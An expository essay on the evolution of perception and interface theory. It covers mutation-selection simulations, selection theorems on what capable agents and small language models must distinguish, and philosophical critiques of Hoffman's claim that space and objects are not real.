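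In the four-state world, a population could get stuck at an encoding that isn't the best. Suppose an animal has two percepts and the first-bit task has 60% of the weight. Keeping the first bit gives a risk of 0.10, and keeping the second gives 0.15. If each mutation changes the percept of only one state, every mutation from either encoding produces an uneven split, such as {00,01,10} {11}, with a risk of 0.167. A population that keeps the second bit therefore has to pass through a worse encoding to reach the best one.

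If animals with uneven splits can breed, a few of their descendants will keep the first bit, and in an infinite population those descendants will take over. If all such animals die before breeding, the population remains trapped. In a finite population, the second mutation may also take a very long time to appear, even when animals with uneven splits can breed. Dalla Riva shows that large finite populations follow the infinite model closely over any fixed number of generations, but that result doesn't limit how long the mutation could take.

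Dalla Riva calls the outcome the "best mutation-accessible optimum", which is accurate only if mutation is rare enough. In his theorem, the group with the highest long-run growth rate wins, and that group may not contain the best single encoding. Suppose one group has encodings with fitnesses of 1 and 0.5, a second has two encodings, each with fitness 0.95, and 10% of offspring switch to the other encoding in their group. The first group's growth rate is about 0.91 and the second's is 0.95, so the second wins. If only 1% switch, the first group wins.

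These obstacles do not favour interface theory over its rivals. As Dalla Riva points out, a developmental constraint that blocks a veridical encoding could equally block an interface encoding.

### Why small penalties fail

Even when a population can reach the best encoding, selection has to keep removing the harmful variants that mutation produces. Suppose a fraction $u$ of the offspring of agents with the best encoding merge two particular states, which gives those offspring a risk of $R$. Suppose also that the best encoding has no risk and that reverse mutations are too rare to matter.

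The best encoding keeps a constant share only if its fitness, reduced by the offspring it loses to mutation, equals the population's mean fitness. If $m$ is the share of agents that merge the pair, this means $C(1-u)=C-mR$, and so

$$m=\frac{uC}{R}$$

The table shows the result when $C$ is 1 and one offspring in 1,000 acquires the merge.

| Risk from the merge | Share of agents with the merge | Mean risk |
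|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 0.0002 | Almost 100% | 0.0002 |

In the last row, the merge reduces fitness by less than the best encoding loses to mutation, so selection and mutation cannot balance and the merge spreads through almost the whole population.

Selection against small risks is also slow. Without mutation, the better encoding doubles its numbers relative to the other in about 14 generations if the risk is 0.05, but in about 3,500 if the risk is 0.0002. In small populations, random variation in who reproduces can also outweigh selection. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the disadvantage is smaller than one divided by the population size, which is 0.2% in a population of 500.

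In the follow-up on language models, Dalla Riva predicts a similar pattern but attributes it to a different cause, pressure towards simpler encodings, which removes the distinctions that improve prediction least.

### Simulations with eleven states

Dalla Riva tested the theory with 11 world states, 11 percepts and populations of 500. He compared six families of tasks, running 30 replicates of 5,000 generations under each set of conditions. In four families, a state's value is a randomly weighted sum of its features. These four differ in the ratio of the largest variance among the weights to the smallest. The other two use beta curves, like those in Berke and colleagues' simulations.

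The table gives each family's separation margin, the smallest task distance between any two states. The third column gives the lowest possible risk from merging one pair of states, assuming all states are equally likely.

| Task family | Separation margin | Lowest risk from a merge | Fully veridical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums, ratio 1 | 1.0 | 0.045 | About 63% |
| Weighted sums, ratio 10 | 0.22 | 0.010 | About 17% |
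| Wide beta curves | 0.049 | 0.002 | Near zero |
| Weighted sums, ratio 100 | 0.026 | 0.001 | Near zero |
| Narrow beta curves | 0.009 | 0.0004 | Near zero |
| Weighted sums, ratio 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | Near zero |

An encoding chosen at random would give every state its own percept only 0.014% of the time, so 63% is strong evidence of selection. The figure falls short of 100% partly because the agents have no spare percepts. With 11 states and 11 percepts, any mutation that changes one state's percept in a fully veridical encoding merges that state with another.

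Full veridicality is also a strict standard, since an encoding fails if it merges even one of the 55 pairs.

The preprint gives an approximate threshold for the margin, above which selection can preserve every distinction despite mutation:

$$\delta^*\approx\frac{2C\varepsilon}{\pi_{\min}^2}\approx 0.48$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the mutation rate and $\pi_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state. According to one caption, only the first family has all its pairs above the threshold, but according to another, the second family does too. Going by the stated margin of 0.22, which is below 0.48, the first caption is correct.

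But the stated threshold is probably too high, because it relies on the preprint's loose lower bound for the risk from a merge, $\pi_{\min}^2\delta$. With 11 equally likely states, the tighter bound of $\tfrac12\pi_{\min}\delta$ is 5.5 times as large, which lowers the threshold to about 0.09. The second family is then above the threshold and the wide beta curves are below it, which matches the results. Both thresholds are rough guides, because the share of veridical agents changes gradually with the margin.

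The number of tasks per generation made little difference within any family, as expected from the cancellation of $T$. More tasks mainly reduce the effect of luck in any one generation. In separate runs with two percepts, mean risk settled at about 0.08 whether agents faced 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tasks per generation.

The number of goals mattered much more in Berke and colleagues' simulations than in Dalla Riva's. Berke and colleagues kept a small, lopsided set of payoff functions fixed throughout a run. Dalla Riva draws new tasks every generation, so a lineage eventually faces the full range of tasks even if each generation faces only one. He presents his task count as the counterpart of theirs, but his is the number of tasks per generation and theirs is the number of payoff functions in the whole run.

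He also ran an exact version of the model with four states and no random sampling. When agents had enough percepts to make every distinction their tasks required, at least 93% of the final population had ecologically veridical encodings. When agents had only two percepts and their tasks required distinguishing all four states, the population settled on encodings that merged some states, because two percepts cannot distinguish four states.

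### Low risk without full accuracy

Mean risk ended between 0.01 and 0.05 in all six families. The most veridical populations did not have the lowest risk, and the family with 63% fully veridical agents had the highest.

The balance between mutation and selection explains this. When selection can keep a merge rare, the merge adds $mR=uC$ to mean risk regardless of how harmful it is, because more harmful merges are rarer, as in the first two rows of the earlier table. A nearly harmless merge can spread to everyone and still add less, as in the third row.

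In the family with a margin of 1.0, every merge is quite harmful, so each one that mutation keeps producing raises mean risk noticeably. In the families with tiny margins, most agents merge some pairs of states, but these merges add little to mean risk because the paired states have nearly equal values on every task. Dalla Riva therefore warns against using mean risk to judge how veridical a population is. Agents that perform well make the distinctions that have large effects on fitness, but they may still merge many states whose values differ only slightly on their tasks.

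### Neutral merging and drift

When distinguishing two states doesn't help with any task, selection neither favours nor opposes merging them, so mutation and chance decide the outcome. In a population of 500, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 500 chance of eventually spreading to everyone, whether it merges two states or separates them.

Dalla Riva suggests that interface encodings win under a single task because of how mutations spread among equally fit encodings. To check this in the four-state world, suppose that only the first bit matters, four percepts are available, each mutation gives one random state a different random percept, and any agent that merges states with different first bits leaves no offspring.

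Of the 84 percept assignments that preserve the first bit, 12 use two percepts, 48 use three and 24 use all four. A small population drifting among them would spend about 14% of its time with the two-percept interface encodings and 29% with the fully veridical four-percept ones.

A large population behaves differently because mutations are less dangerous to agents that merge more states. Of the 12 possible mutations to a two-percept encoding, 8 preserve the first bit, compared with 4 of 12 for a fully veridical encoding. Agents with two percepts therefore lose fewer offspring, and their share rises to 20%. But fully veridical agents also make up 20%, and the remaining 60% use three percepts.

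Under these assumptions, drift does not make the interface encoding the most common one. It would if mutations destroyed distinctions much more often than they created them. That is plausible for a complex organ such as an eye, because far more mutations can damage it than improve it.

### Networks that evolve to catch blocks

*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) measured how well simulated agents performed and how much information their internal states contained about the world. Each agent moves along the bottom of a 20 × 20 grid while blocks fall diagonally towards it. It must catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide.

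The agent has four upward-looking sensors with a two-unit gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the size of the block. The sensors therefore merge states that the agent needs to tell apart for the task, but it can separate many of them by comparing the current pattern with an earlier one. It also needs at least two readings to tell which way a block is moving.

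The researchers defined representation as the information that internal states $M$ carry about the environment $E$ beyond what the sensors $S$ already show:

$$R_{\text{rep}}=I(E;M\mid S)$$

A camera scores zero, because the light reaching it fully determines its internal state. To calculate the measure, Marstaller and colleagues reduced the environment to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor detects a block, which side the block is on, how large it is and which way it is moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters.

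In one study, populations of 100 agents evolved for 10,000 generations, with 200 runs for each of two designs: an artificial neural network whose wiring could evolve, and a "Markov brain", which is a network of logic gates. Fitness depended on how many of 80 possible starting conditions an agent handled correctly.

Average fitness and average representation rose over the generations in both designs. The agents' internal states carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about its current state, so the agents had evolved a form of memory. Yet only 18 of the 200 Markov-brain runs produced a perfect agent. No neural network was perfect, although the best handled 77 of the 80 conditions and average fitness was still rising when the runs ended.

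A rise in both representation and fitness over time is weak evidence that representation improves performance, since any two traits that increase during evolution will appear related. Comparing the final agents from separate runs is a better test. In that comparison, the correlation between representation and fitness was 0.55 among Markov brains but −0.10 among neural networks, which is not significantly different from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that information was harder to store in their neural networks because each unit could only apply a smooth function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

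*Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) gives two further reasons why the measure need not track fitness. An agent may represent an approaching threat and fail to respond, or it may do well by reacting to its sensors alone. Agents cannot succeed at the block-catching task by reacting alone, because it requires memory. The agents' sensors never evolve, so the experiment shows how agents can compensate when their sensors merge states, but not whether selection would have stopped the sensors from merging them.

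## Proofs and tests for agents selected by performance

Researchers who study artificial agents can start with an agent that already performs well and work out what it must be able to distinguish, without asking whether evolution would ever reach a good encoding. John Wentworth called such results *selection theorems* in a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum.

A selection theorem depends only on how well an agent does on a stated set of tasks, so it applies whether the agent evolved, learned from experience or was engineered. Evolution by natural selection requires a population whose members vary, inherit their encodings and reproduce at different rates. A selection theorem assumes none of these, so it can show what good performers must be like but not that any will appear.

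Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Following Wentworth, Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents need world models* (2025) that the proof shows only that, under its assumptions, a good regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition. Later theorems avoid this problem by using tasks on which a constant response does badly.

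### Betting on what happens next

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) treats prediction as a series of bets. The agent cannot see the whole state of the world, but its memory keeps some of its *history* of past observations and actions. A test specifies a sequence of actions and an event that may follow them. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, carries out the actions, and succeeds if it bet correctly.

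If the event has probability $p$, the better bet succeeds with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. The *margin* $m$ is the distance between $p$ and one half. The agent's *regret* $\delta$ is the fraction of the best attainable success rate that it misses. If it makes the worse bet with probability $w$, then

$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For an event with a 90% probability, the margin is 0.4 and the fraction is 8/9. An agent that makes the worse bet a quarter of the time succeeds in 70% of cases instead of 90%, so its regret is 2/9.

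The main theorem concerns average regret, $\bar\delta$, over a chosen mix of histories and tests. Let $q_\gamma$ be the share of cases with a margin of at least $\gamma$. In those cases, the average probability of making the worse bet is at most

$$\frac{\bar\delta}{q_\gamma\,c(\gamma)},\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

Suppose that in half of all cases the better bet has at least a 90% chance of success, and that the agent's average regret is 2%. The agent can then make the worse bet in at most 4.5% of the cases in that half. Limiting average regret is a realistic requirement because an agent that is good overall may still fail completely at a few tasks.

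This theorem alone does not show that the agent needs a memory. Suppose half the test questions are whether the sun will rise tomorrow and half are whether it will fail to rise. An agent can answer both correctly without remembering anything, because the right answer depends only on the question. These questions meet Nayebi's requirement that each answer be clearly right in a reasonable share of cases. An agent needs memory when the same question has different answers after different histories.

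### What it costs to merge two histories

Suppose a mouse watches a burrow that looks the same every evening. On half the evenings it has seen a snake go in, and on the other half it has seen the snake leave. The mouse bets on whether a snake will come out within the hour. The probability is 90% if the snake went in and 10% if it left.

A mouse that remembers what it saw wins 90% of its bets. A mouse whose memory merges the two histories must bet on the snake with the same probability $q$ in both cases, so its success rate is

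$$\tfrac12\,[0.9q+0.1(1-q)]+\tfrac12\,[0.1q+0.9(1-q)]=\tfrac12$$

Whatever $q$ is, the mouse wins half its bets, and its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%.

Nayebi proves the general version. If a fraction $Q$ of the cases in an evaluation pair two histories that the agent merges with a test on which they call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$, then average regret is at least $Q\,c(\gamma)/2$. In the example, $c(0.4)/2$ is 4/9, which is what the mouse loses. Even if only 5% of cases are of this kind, the merge produces an average regret of at least 2.2%, so an agent with a lower average regret can't be merging those histories.

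The theorem compares histories that end with the same observation. The block-catching agents in the previous section had such histories, since their sensors merged states that memory could separate. But the calculation does not require the histories to end with the same observation, and it works equally well for two world states that share a percept.

Merging does not change the bets if the probabilities are 90% and 60%, because the snake is the better bet in both cases. Nayebi shows that even perfect bets of this kind do not generally reveal how likely the agent thinks an event is. He therefore replaces the option of betting against the event with a lottery that has a known chance of success.

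When the lottery pays off 75% of the time, a mouse that remembers which history it saw can bet on the snake after seeing it go in and take the lottery after the other history, winning 82.5% of the time on average. A mouse that merges the two histories wins 75% of the time whichever option it takes. The merge can therefore be detected with the wider set of tasks, but not with the first set.

A researcher who offers an agent many lotteries can estimate the agent's probabilities from its choices. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of these estimates is at most $2\bar\delta_K+1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta_K$ is the average regret. For an agent with zero regret and ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

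In the version published in the proceedings of an August 2026 conference, Nayebi also argues that agents in changing conditions need lasting internal variables that resemble some functions of emotion. The proof is the same as before. If the right bet depends on the season, for example, the agent must track the season in memory. The comparison with emotion is an interpretation of this result and does not affect the mathematics.

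### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, but they assume more about the world and the agent. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the full state at each step and chooses its action without randomness.

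The agent can also pursue any goal in a large family. A goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The paper shows that the agent's choices then determine a *world model*, defined as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

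Suppose a crow breaks a shell on 30% of its drops onto a rock. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, but it must commit to one first: at most $r$ of its next 100 drops break a shell, or more than $r$ do.

When $r$ is low, the best choice is "more than $r$". The experimenter repeats the question with higher values of $r$. A crow that always chooses best switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 30, the median number of breakages. The experimenter divides 30 by 100 and so gets the probability, 0.3, from the crow's choices alone.

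A less successful crow may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with 100 shells has 201 sub-goals, because the crow has to return to the rock before each drop. The table gives the largest possible error for different numbers of shells and values of $\delta$.

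| Shells in the goal | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

When goals are long enough, even a poor performer's choices reveal the probability accurately. In the last column, the crow's choices about 10,000 shells reveal it to within 0.014, even if the crow succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

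Rare events are an exception, because an agent with limited goals can be ignorant of them. If a shell breaks once in 1,000 drops, the bound for a perfect agent and 100 shells is about 0.003, three times the true probability.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length $n$. Nayebi later proved a similar result for agents that have low regret only on average and may choose actions at random.

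### Why short-sighted agents escape

Short-sighted agents do not need a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at every goal it must reach with its next action, its choices place no useful limit on any individual probability.

A crow that wants to break just one shell, right now, only has to know that rock is better than sand. It makes the same choice whether shells break on rock 30% or 90% of the time, so the choice reveals which surface ranks higher but not how likely a shell is to break on either.

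The crow may still need to distinguish states. If rock is best on one beach and a road is best on another, a crow that merges the beaches will choose badly on one of them. An agent with short-sighted goals doesn't need to know how likely each result is, but it can still do worse by merging states.

These theorems only partly support Worden's argument that animals need internal models to choose long sequences of movements, because the information in an agent's choices could take any form inside the agent. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

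The proof also assumes that the agent sees every state in full and that its goals refer to individual states, which rules out the merging that this debate is about. The theorem does add structure that the payoff models lack, namely which states follow from which actions.

The theorem proved by Richens and colleagues implies that an animal able to achieve many multi-step goals must have the relevant information, but it doesn't explain why selection would favour animals that can achieve such goals. Uncertain food supplies and complex societies are possible explanations. Richens and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that their result could explain how abilities such as planning and social reasoning arose in nature without appeal to such special causes.

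### Languages as world states

Dalla Riva used very small language models to study his theory of perception in a setting where he could calculate every quantity. Language models predict the next token, a small unit of text such as a letter, from the text before it, called the context. In his setting, the world states are languages and each context is a task.

The theory assumes that a single encoding serves every task. These models satisfy that assumption better than animals do, because the numbers that determine a model's behaviour stay fixed once training ends. A prompt can change how the model uses its distinctions but can't give it new ones. Retraining the model separately for each task would break the assumption.

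Dalla Riva proves that the lowest average prediction loss an encoding $p$ allows is

$$L^*(p)=H(Y\mid C,W)+\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sum_x\pi_x\,\mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token $Y$ that remains even when the predictor knows the context $C$ and the language $W$. The second is the extra loss from merging. For each group of languages that share a percept $x$, with total probability $\pi_x$, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ measures how much their predictions in context $c$ differ from the group's average prediction. It is zero only if all the predictions are the same.

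The extra loss is zero exactly when the encoding merges only languages that no context with weight in training distinguishes, as in the zero-risk theorem for perception.

Suppose two languages are equally common, and after a certain context the next letter is "e" with probability 90% in one and 10% in the other. The best a model that merges them can do is predict "e" with probability 50%, which adds 0.53 bits of loss. If the probabilities are 90% and 60%, merging still adds 0.09 bits. So prediction loss penalises the kind of merge that made no difference to the mouse's simple bets.

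The texts were *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in five languages, Dante's *Commedia* in seven and the *Communist Manifesto* in ten. Dalla Riva replaced accented letters with plain ones and split the texts into short pieces. He used parts of *Alice* and the *Manifesto* that he had kept out of training to calculate how many groups of languages an encoding would have to distinguish. The number rose from 1 to 2, 3 and then 5 as he enlarged the task ecology.

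These counts come from the texts, so they do not show how many groups a trained model distinguished. The extra loss also matched the Jensen-Shannon term exactly, as it must, because the theorem makes the two quantities identical. The match is therefore a check on the calculation, not independent evidence for the theory.

As in the four-state world, the formula also gives the penalty above which each distinction is no longer worth encoding. If the penalty per bit is $\beta$, two equally common languages are worth distinguishing only if doing so reduces prediction loss within the pair by more than $\beta$ bits. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the encoding should separate the languages in the first example and merge those in the second. Dalla Riva calculated the best encodings for the *Commedia* and the *Manifesto* at increasing penalties. The encodings merged languages in the order this rule predicts,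 with one exception for the *Manifesto*.

### Failures outside training

Dalla Riva trained models on English, French and German. Their prediction loss rose when he tested them on Italian and Finnish, and rose again on a Latin-letter transcription of the Voynich manuscript, a text in an undeciphered script. The models also disagreed with each other more on the unfamiliar texts.

He interprets this as the loss his theorem predicts when new tasks need distinctions that training did not reward, but other explanations are just as likely. A model might distinguish Italian from French and still predict Italian badly because it never learned which letters follow which in Italian. That would be a fault in the readout, not the encoding. Some texts are also harder to predict even for a model that knows the language, and the experiment does not separate this difficulty from the loss due to merging.

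A second experiment tests more directly whether new tasks create distinctions. Dalla Riva trained models on programs in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets, and varied the share of the training text that kept its brackets. He then compared how well the models predicted valid code with how well they predicted code whose brackets had been shuffled.

Models that had never seen brackets predicted valid and invalid code equally well. When a tenth of the text kept its brackets, valid code had an advantage of 0.46 in prediction loss, and when all of it did, the advantage was 0.78. Nobody had labelled any code as valid or invalid, so the models learned the difference by predicting text.

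He also let this share evolve. Models that did better on the bracket test were more likely to pass on their training recipe, with small changes, to the next generation. Over 25 generations, the average share of text with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. This process includes inheritance, unlike the training of a single model, but the offspring inherit a training recipe rather than an encoding. Dalla Riva compares training to an individual's development and reserves the term "evolution" for selection among lineages of models.

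### From tested agents to animals

Selection theorems are most useful to biologists for interpreting behaviour. If a real mouse won clearly more than half of its bets on the burrow, biologists could conclude without examining its brain that it retained some difference between the two histories. But the experiment would not show whether selection favoured this ability because of snakes, for some other reason or not at all.

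Another limit, which Nayebi acknowledges, is that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, merging bottles with females, as the jewel beetle does, would lower an agent's score only if the evaluation included bottles.

A researcher can choose how often each test occurs, but in the wild the environment determines how often a distinction matters. If the burrow decision made up one in 10,000 of the mouse's choices, merging the histories would produce an average regret of only about 0.00004. If fitness were proportional to success, selection would then be too weak to preserve the distinction at the mutation rate of one in 1,000 used in the previous section.

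A wild mouse doesn't have to bet either. It can limit its loss by avoiding the burrow every evening, like the person who jumps away from every hosepipe.

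## What the models imply about truth and reality

Hoffman uses these models to argue that space, time and physical objects belong to human perception and are not features of reality. He and his co-authors made this five-step argument in 2015, and it is the theme of his 2019 book *The Case Against Reality*.

1. Natural selection shapes perception, and only reproductive payoff counts in selection.
2. Payoffs almost never preserve the structure of the world.
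3. Human perceptions therefore almost certainly lack the structure of the world.
4. Humans perceive the world as objects in space and time.
5. Space, time and objects are therefore features of a human interface and not of reality.

Hoffman and colleagues accept that, if their theory is right, an object has no position when nobody perceives it, and no physical object causes anything, so neurons do not cause behaviour. They call these claims predictions and say the theory is false if either one fails. They also point out that some interpretations of quantum theory deny that an electron has a position before anyone measures it. But particles always have definite positions in the pilot-wave interpretation, which predicts the same results for ordinary quantum experiments, so those experiments do not favour Hoffman's view.

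In his Psychonomic Society commentary, Hummel objected that the theory ends in solipsism, the view that one can know only that one's own mind exists. Hoffman and his co-authors replied that an objective reality exists whether or not a particular person perceives it. In their view, two people looking at a car each have a separate experience of a car, and whatever produces those experiences does not resemble a car. Similarly, two players of an online game can compete to steal the same Porsche even though there is no Porsche behind either screen.

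This reply avoids solipsism, but it includes a claim about the hidden reality that the argument does not support. If perception evolved without regard to truth, the way things look is poor evidence that space exists, but it does not follow that space doesn't exist. Similarly, a stopped clock that reads noon is no evidence about whether it is noon.

To close this gap, Hoffman needs to show that a match between perception and reality would be an extraordinary coincidence. He relies on the payoff theorems, whose tiny probabilities depend on treating all payoff functions as equally likely. Hoffman and colleagues also call their theory "metaphysically neutral", because it assumes nothing about the world except that its events can have probabilities. Yet in the same paper they deny that physical objects exist independently of minds, a denial that a theory neutral about the world cannot support.

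### A symmetry on a spiral staircase

Hoffman and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that an observer could perceive space and time in a world that has neither. It concerns symmetries, such as the fact that four quarter-turns bring a person back to the direction they started from. The theorem assumes that an action changes percepts in a regular way:

$$p(g\cdot w)=g\cdot p(w)$$

Here $p$ is the encoding, $w$ is a world state and $g$ is an action. The equation means that the percept after an action depends only on the action and the percept before it.

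Perceptions can have a symmetry that the world lacks. Someone who climbs a spiral staircase and notices only which way they are facing will perceive north, east, south, west and then north again. Their percepts form a closed cycle, even though they are now one floor higher. Hoffman and colleagues apply this result to the symmetries that physicists attribute to space and time, and conclude that an observer could "invent" space-time.

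The climber misses the height but perceives the direction correctly. All the steps where the climber faces north form one group, and a quarter-turn always leads from that group to the group facing east, so the staircase itself contains the cycle of directions that the climber perceives. The theorem's equation guarantees that, in every case, grouping the world states as the encoding does yields groups with the structure that the observer perceives. The theorem therefore shows that the world may contain more than the perceived structure, but not that perceived structure can exist without any counterpart in the world.

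Hoffman and colleagues suggest that perceived space may simply represent the fitness costs of moving around. This suggestion still implies some real structure in the world. Among 100 places there are 4,950 pairs, each with its own cost of movement. If those costs match distances in three-dimensional space, 300 coordinates, three for each place, are enough to reproduce them all. Unrelated costs would not be reproducible from so few numbers, so the pattern must come at least partly from the world.

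Philosophers call Hoffman's argument a *debunking argument* because it tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Korman, in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, points out that some such explanations assume the belief is roughly accurate. For example, to explain why minds represent some regions of space as empty and others as filled, we have to mention that animals need to track such regions accurately to get around.

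Hoffman and colleagues answer a similar objection about meeting a friend. They say that knowing where the friend is helps, just as knowing where an icon is on the desktop helps someone delete a file, but that neither kind of knowledge is about objective reality. The comparison is weak because a user can usually move an icon across the desktop without affecting the file, whereas moving a friend to another city changes how much effort it takes to reach them.

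### Whether a coarse category is false

An encoding that merges states leaves out information, but that doesn't make it false, just as a map without contour lines leaves out the height of the hills without misstating it.

Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, argues that a percept can be true or false only if it has *content*, meaning it represents the world as being a certain way, and that it is true if the world is that way. Hoffman and colleagues instead define the strongest forms of accurate perception as those in which percepts are identical to states of the world. Cohen replies that nobody should want this. The perception of a red tomato is not itself red, and the sentence "snow is white" is not made of snow. Lewandowsky likewise notes that "up" in the world need not be "up" in the brain, but adds that psychologists still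 widely assume one apple feels softer than another because it is softer.

The Psychonomic Society's *Mind that Epistemic Gap! Perceptions Reside Within, not Outside of, Reality* raises a different objection to the definition. The objection is that perceptions really occur, so they are part of reality, and it makes no sense to define them by contrast with it. That is true, but a perception can be real and still inaccurate, as when someone sees a snake in the grass and none is there.

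Cohen's point about content applies to the examples that interface theorists use. Dragonflies find water for their eggs by looking for horizontally polarised light. Oil slicks and shiny tombstones also reflect such light, so dragonflies sometimes lay eggs on them, and the eggs die. Whether the dragonfly's percept is false depends on what it represents, and the same is true of the jewel beetle's percept and the desktop icon.

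| Case | Content that would be false | Content that would be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly at a tombstone | There is water here | There is horizontally polarised light here |
| Beetle on a bottle | This is a suitable mate | This surface is brown, glossy and dimpled |
| Icon for a text file | The computer has a blue rectangle in its corner | The computer has a text file stored under "Desktop" |

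Cohen adds that evolutionary history can't determine which content is correct. Where dragonflies evolved, polarised light and water nearly always occurred together, so selection for detecting one was also selection for detecting the other.

In the can-gathering simulation, merging makes a robot's percept less specific without making it false. A robot that sees 2 to 8 cans as green cannot tell 2 from 5, but if green means "worth at least 3 points", the percept is true of every square that looks green. It would often be false if green meant "exactly 5 cans", but nothing in the simulation gives it that meaning.

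Cohen argues only that anyone who calls a percept false must first give a reason to think it has false content. He does not go further and claim that a percept means "the world is in one of the states that produce this percept". If it did, an encoding without noise could never be wrong. Even the beetle would be right about the bottle, and calling perception true would be uninformative.

Interface theorists have a better reply. Prakash and colleagues count perception as veridical only if its terms are the right ones for describing objective reality. People see a tomato as a round object in a particular place, not as "whatever usually causes this experience". If the world contains no shapes or places, that perception is false even if it is useful. Cohen's argument does not rule out this possibility, but tuning to payoff doesn't establish it either, because a term can depend on payoff and still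 describe things truly. "Edible" depends on what a species can digest, yet it is true that apples are edible for humans.

Cohen also questions whether an animal could perceive only payoffs. No sense organ detects future offspring. The dragonfly tracks its chances of reproducing by tracking polarised light, so selection for tracking those chances is also selection for tracking the light. In the simulations, these are separate traits that can compete. In most real animals, a sense has to respond to some physical property before it can indicate a payoff, which limits how freely selection can group states.

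### Whether the argument defeats itself

Hoffman starts from evolutionary biology, which describes organisms that compete for resources and leave offspring, and concludes that such things do not exist outside perception. If he is right, the evidence for evolutionary biology seems to disappear.

In 2015, Hoffman and colleagues replied that their result applies to perception, not to every mental faculty. Selection might favour accurate arithmetic, because someone who knows that two apples are worth about twice as much as one could make better choices. It might also favour sound reasoning about probability, which protects people from accepting sets of bets that are certain to lose. They claim only that each faculty needs its own study, not that they have shown selection favours accuracy in these two.

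This reply works for the mathematics but not for the biology, because logic and arithmetic cannot establish that humans evolved. The evidence that they did comes from fossils, anatomy, DNA and breeding experiments, all of which people know about through perception.

Hoffman's other reply appeals to *Universal Darwinism*, the idea that evolution is an abstract algorithm. Wherever there is variation, inheritance and selection, the types with higher payoffs spread, whether they are genes, computer programs or something outside space and time. On this view, the argument needs only the algorithm, not physical organisms.

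Bagwell (2023), in *Debunking interface theory*, contends that Hoffman's argument does defeat itself and that the appeal to Universal Darwinism leads to a fatal dilemma. A separate problem with the appeal is that the bare algorithm implies very little about perception. The replicator dynamics favour payoff-tuned encodings in some of the simulations described earlier, fully accurate ones in others, and orderly ones when goals are varied. To reach a conclusion about humans, Hoffman has to add facts, such as that too much water is as deadly as too little. Those facts come from observing bodies and their surroundings, so the argument relies on observations that its conclusion discredits.

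Hoffman could instead present the argument as a *reductio*, which assumes a view in order to show that it undermines itself. He would assume, without having to believe it, that the ordinary picture of organisms in space is true, derive from it that perception does not reveal such a world, and conclude that nobody should trust the picture. This is the best available defence, but it gives up much of interface theory, because the claim that selection shaped a species-specific interface is itself part of the ordinary picture. He would be left with a reason to suspend judgement about space, and even that depends on the disputed step from payoffs to perception.

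In the 1990s the philosopher Alvin Plantinga made a related argument about belief. He argued that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, has reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two, because selection acts on behaviour and a false belief can produce the right behaviour. He imagined a prehistoric man who would like to be eaten by a tiger but runs from every tiger he meets, because he thinks it probably won't eat him and hopes to find one that will. In these models, however, a percept's label is arbitrary and only the response to it matters, whereas a belief makes a claim that people combine with other beliefs and many different desires. The man's false belief about tigers keeps him safe only when combined with his unusual wish, and it would endanger his children when he decided where they could play. Because people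 use the same beliefs for many purposes, selection should tend to favour true beliefs about everyday matters. It should favour true beliefs about metaphysics much less, since they seldom affect survival.

### Measurement and science

Hoffman and colleagues give two reasons why checking the distance to a rock with a ruler or a laser does not prove that perception is accurate. First, perception often disagrees with measurement. The sun and moon look about equally far away, but the sun is almost 400 times as far. In one of the vision scientist Jan Koenderink's studies, people judging the directions of objects in pictures made errors of up to 100 degrees. Second, even when perception and measurement agree, both describe the world in terms such as distance, and Hoffman doubts that reality contains anything those terms describe. Agreement between people does not prove accuracy either, because a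 whole species can share a perception that is not objectively true, as flies do when they find dung tasty.

These two reasons are hard to reconcile. The example of the sun and moon relies on measured distance being the truth that perception gets wrong. If measurements are also part of the interface, the mismatch is between two parts of the interface and is not evidence about reality.

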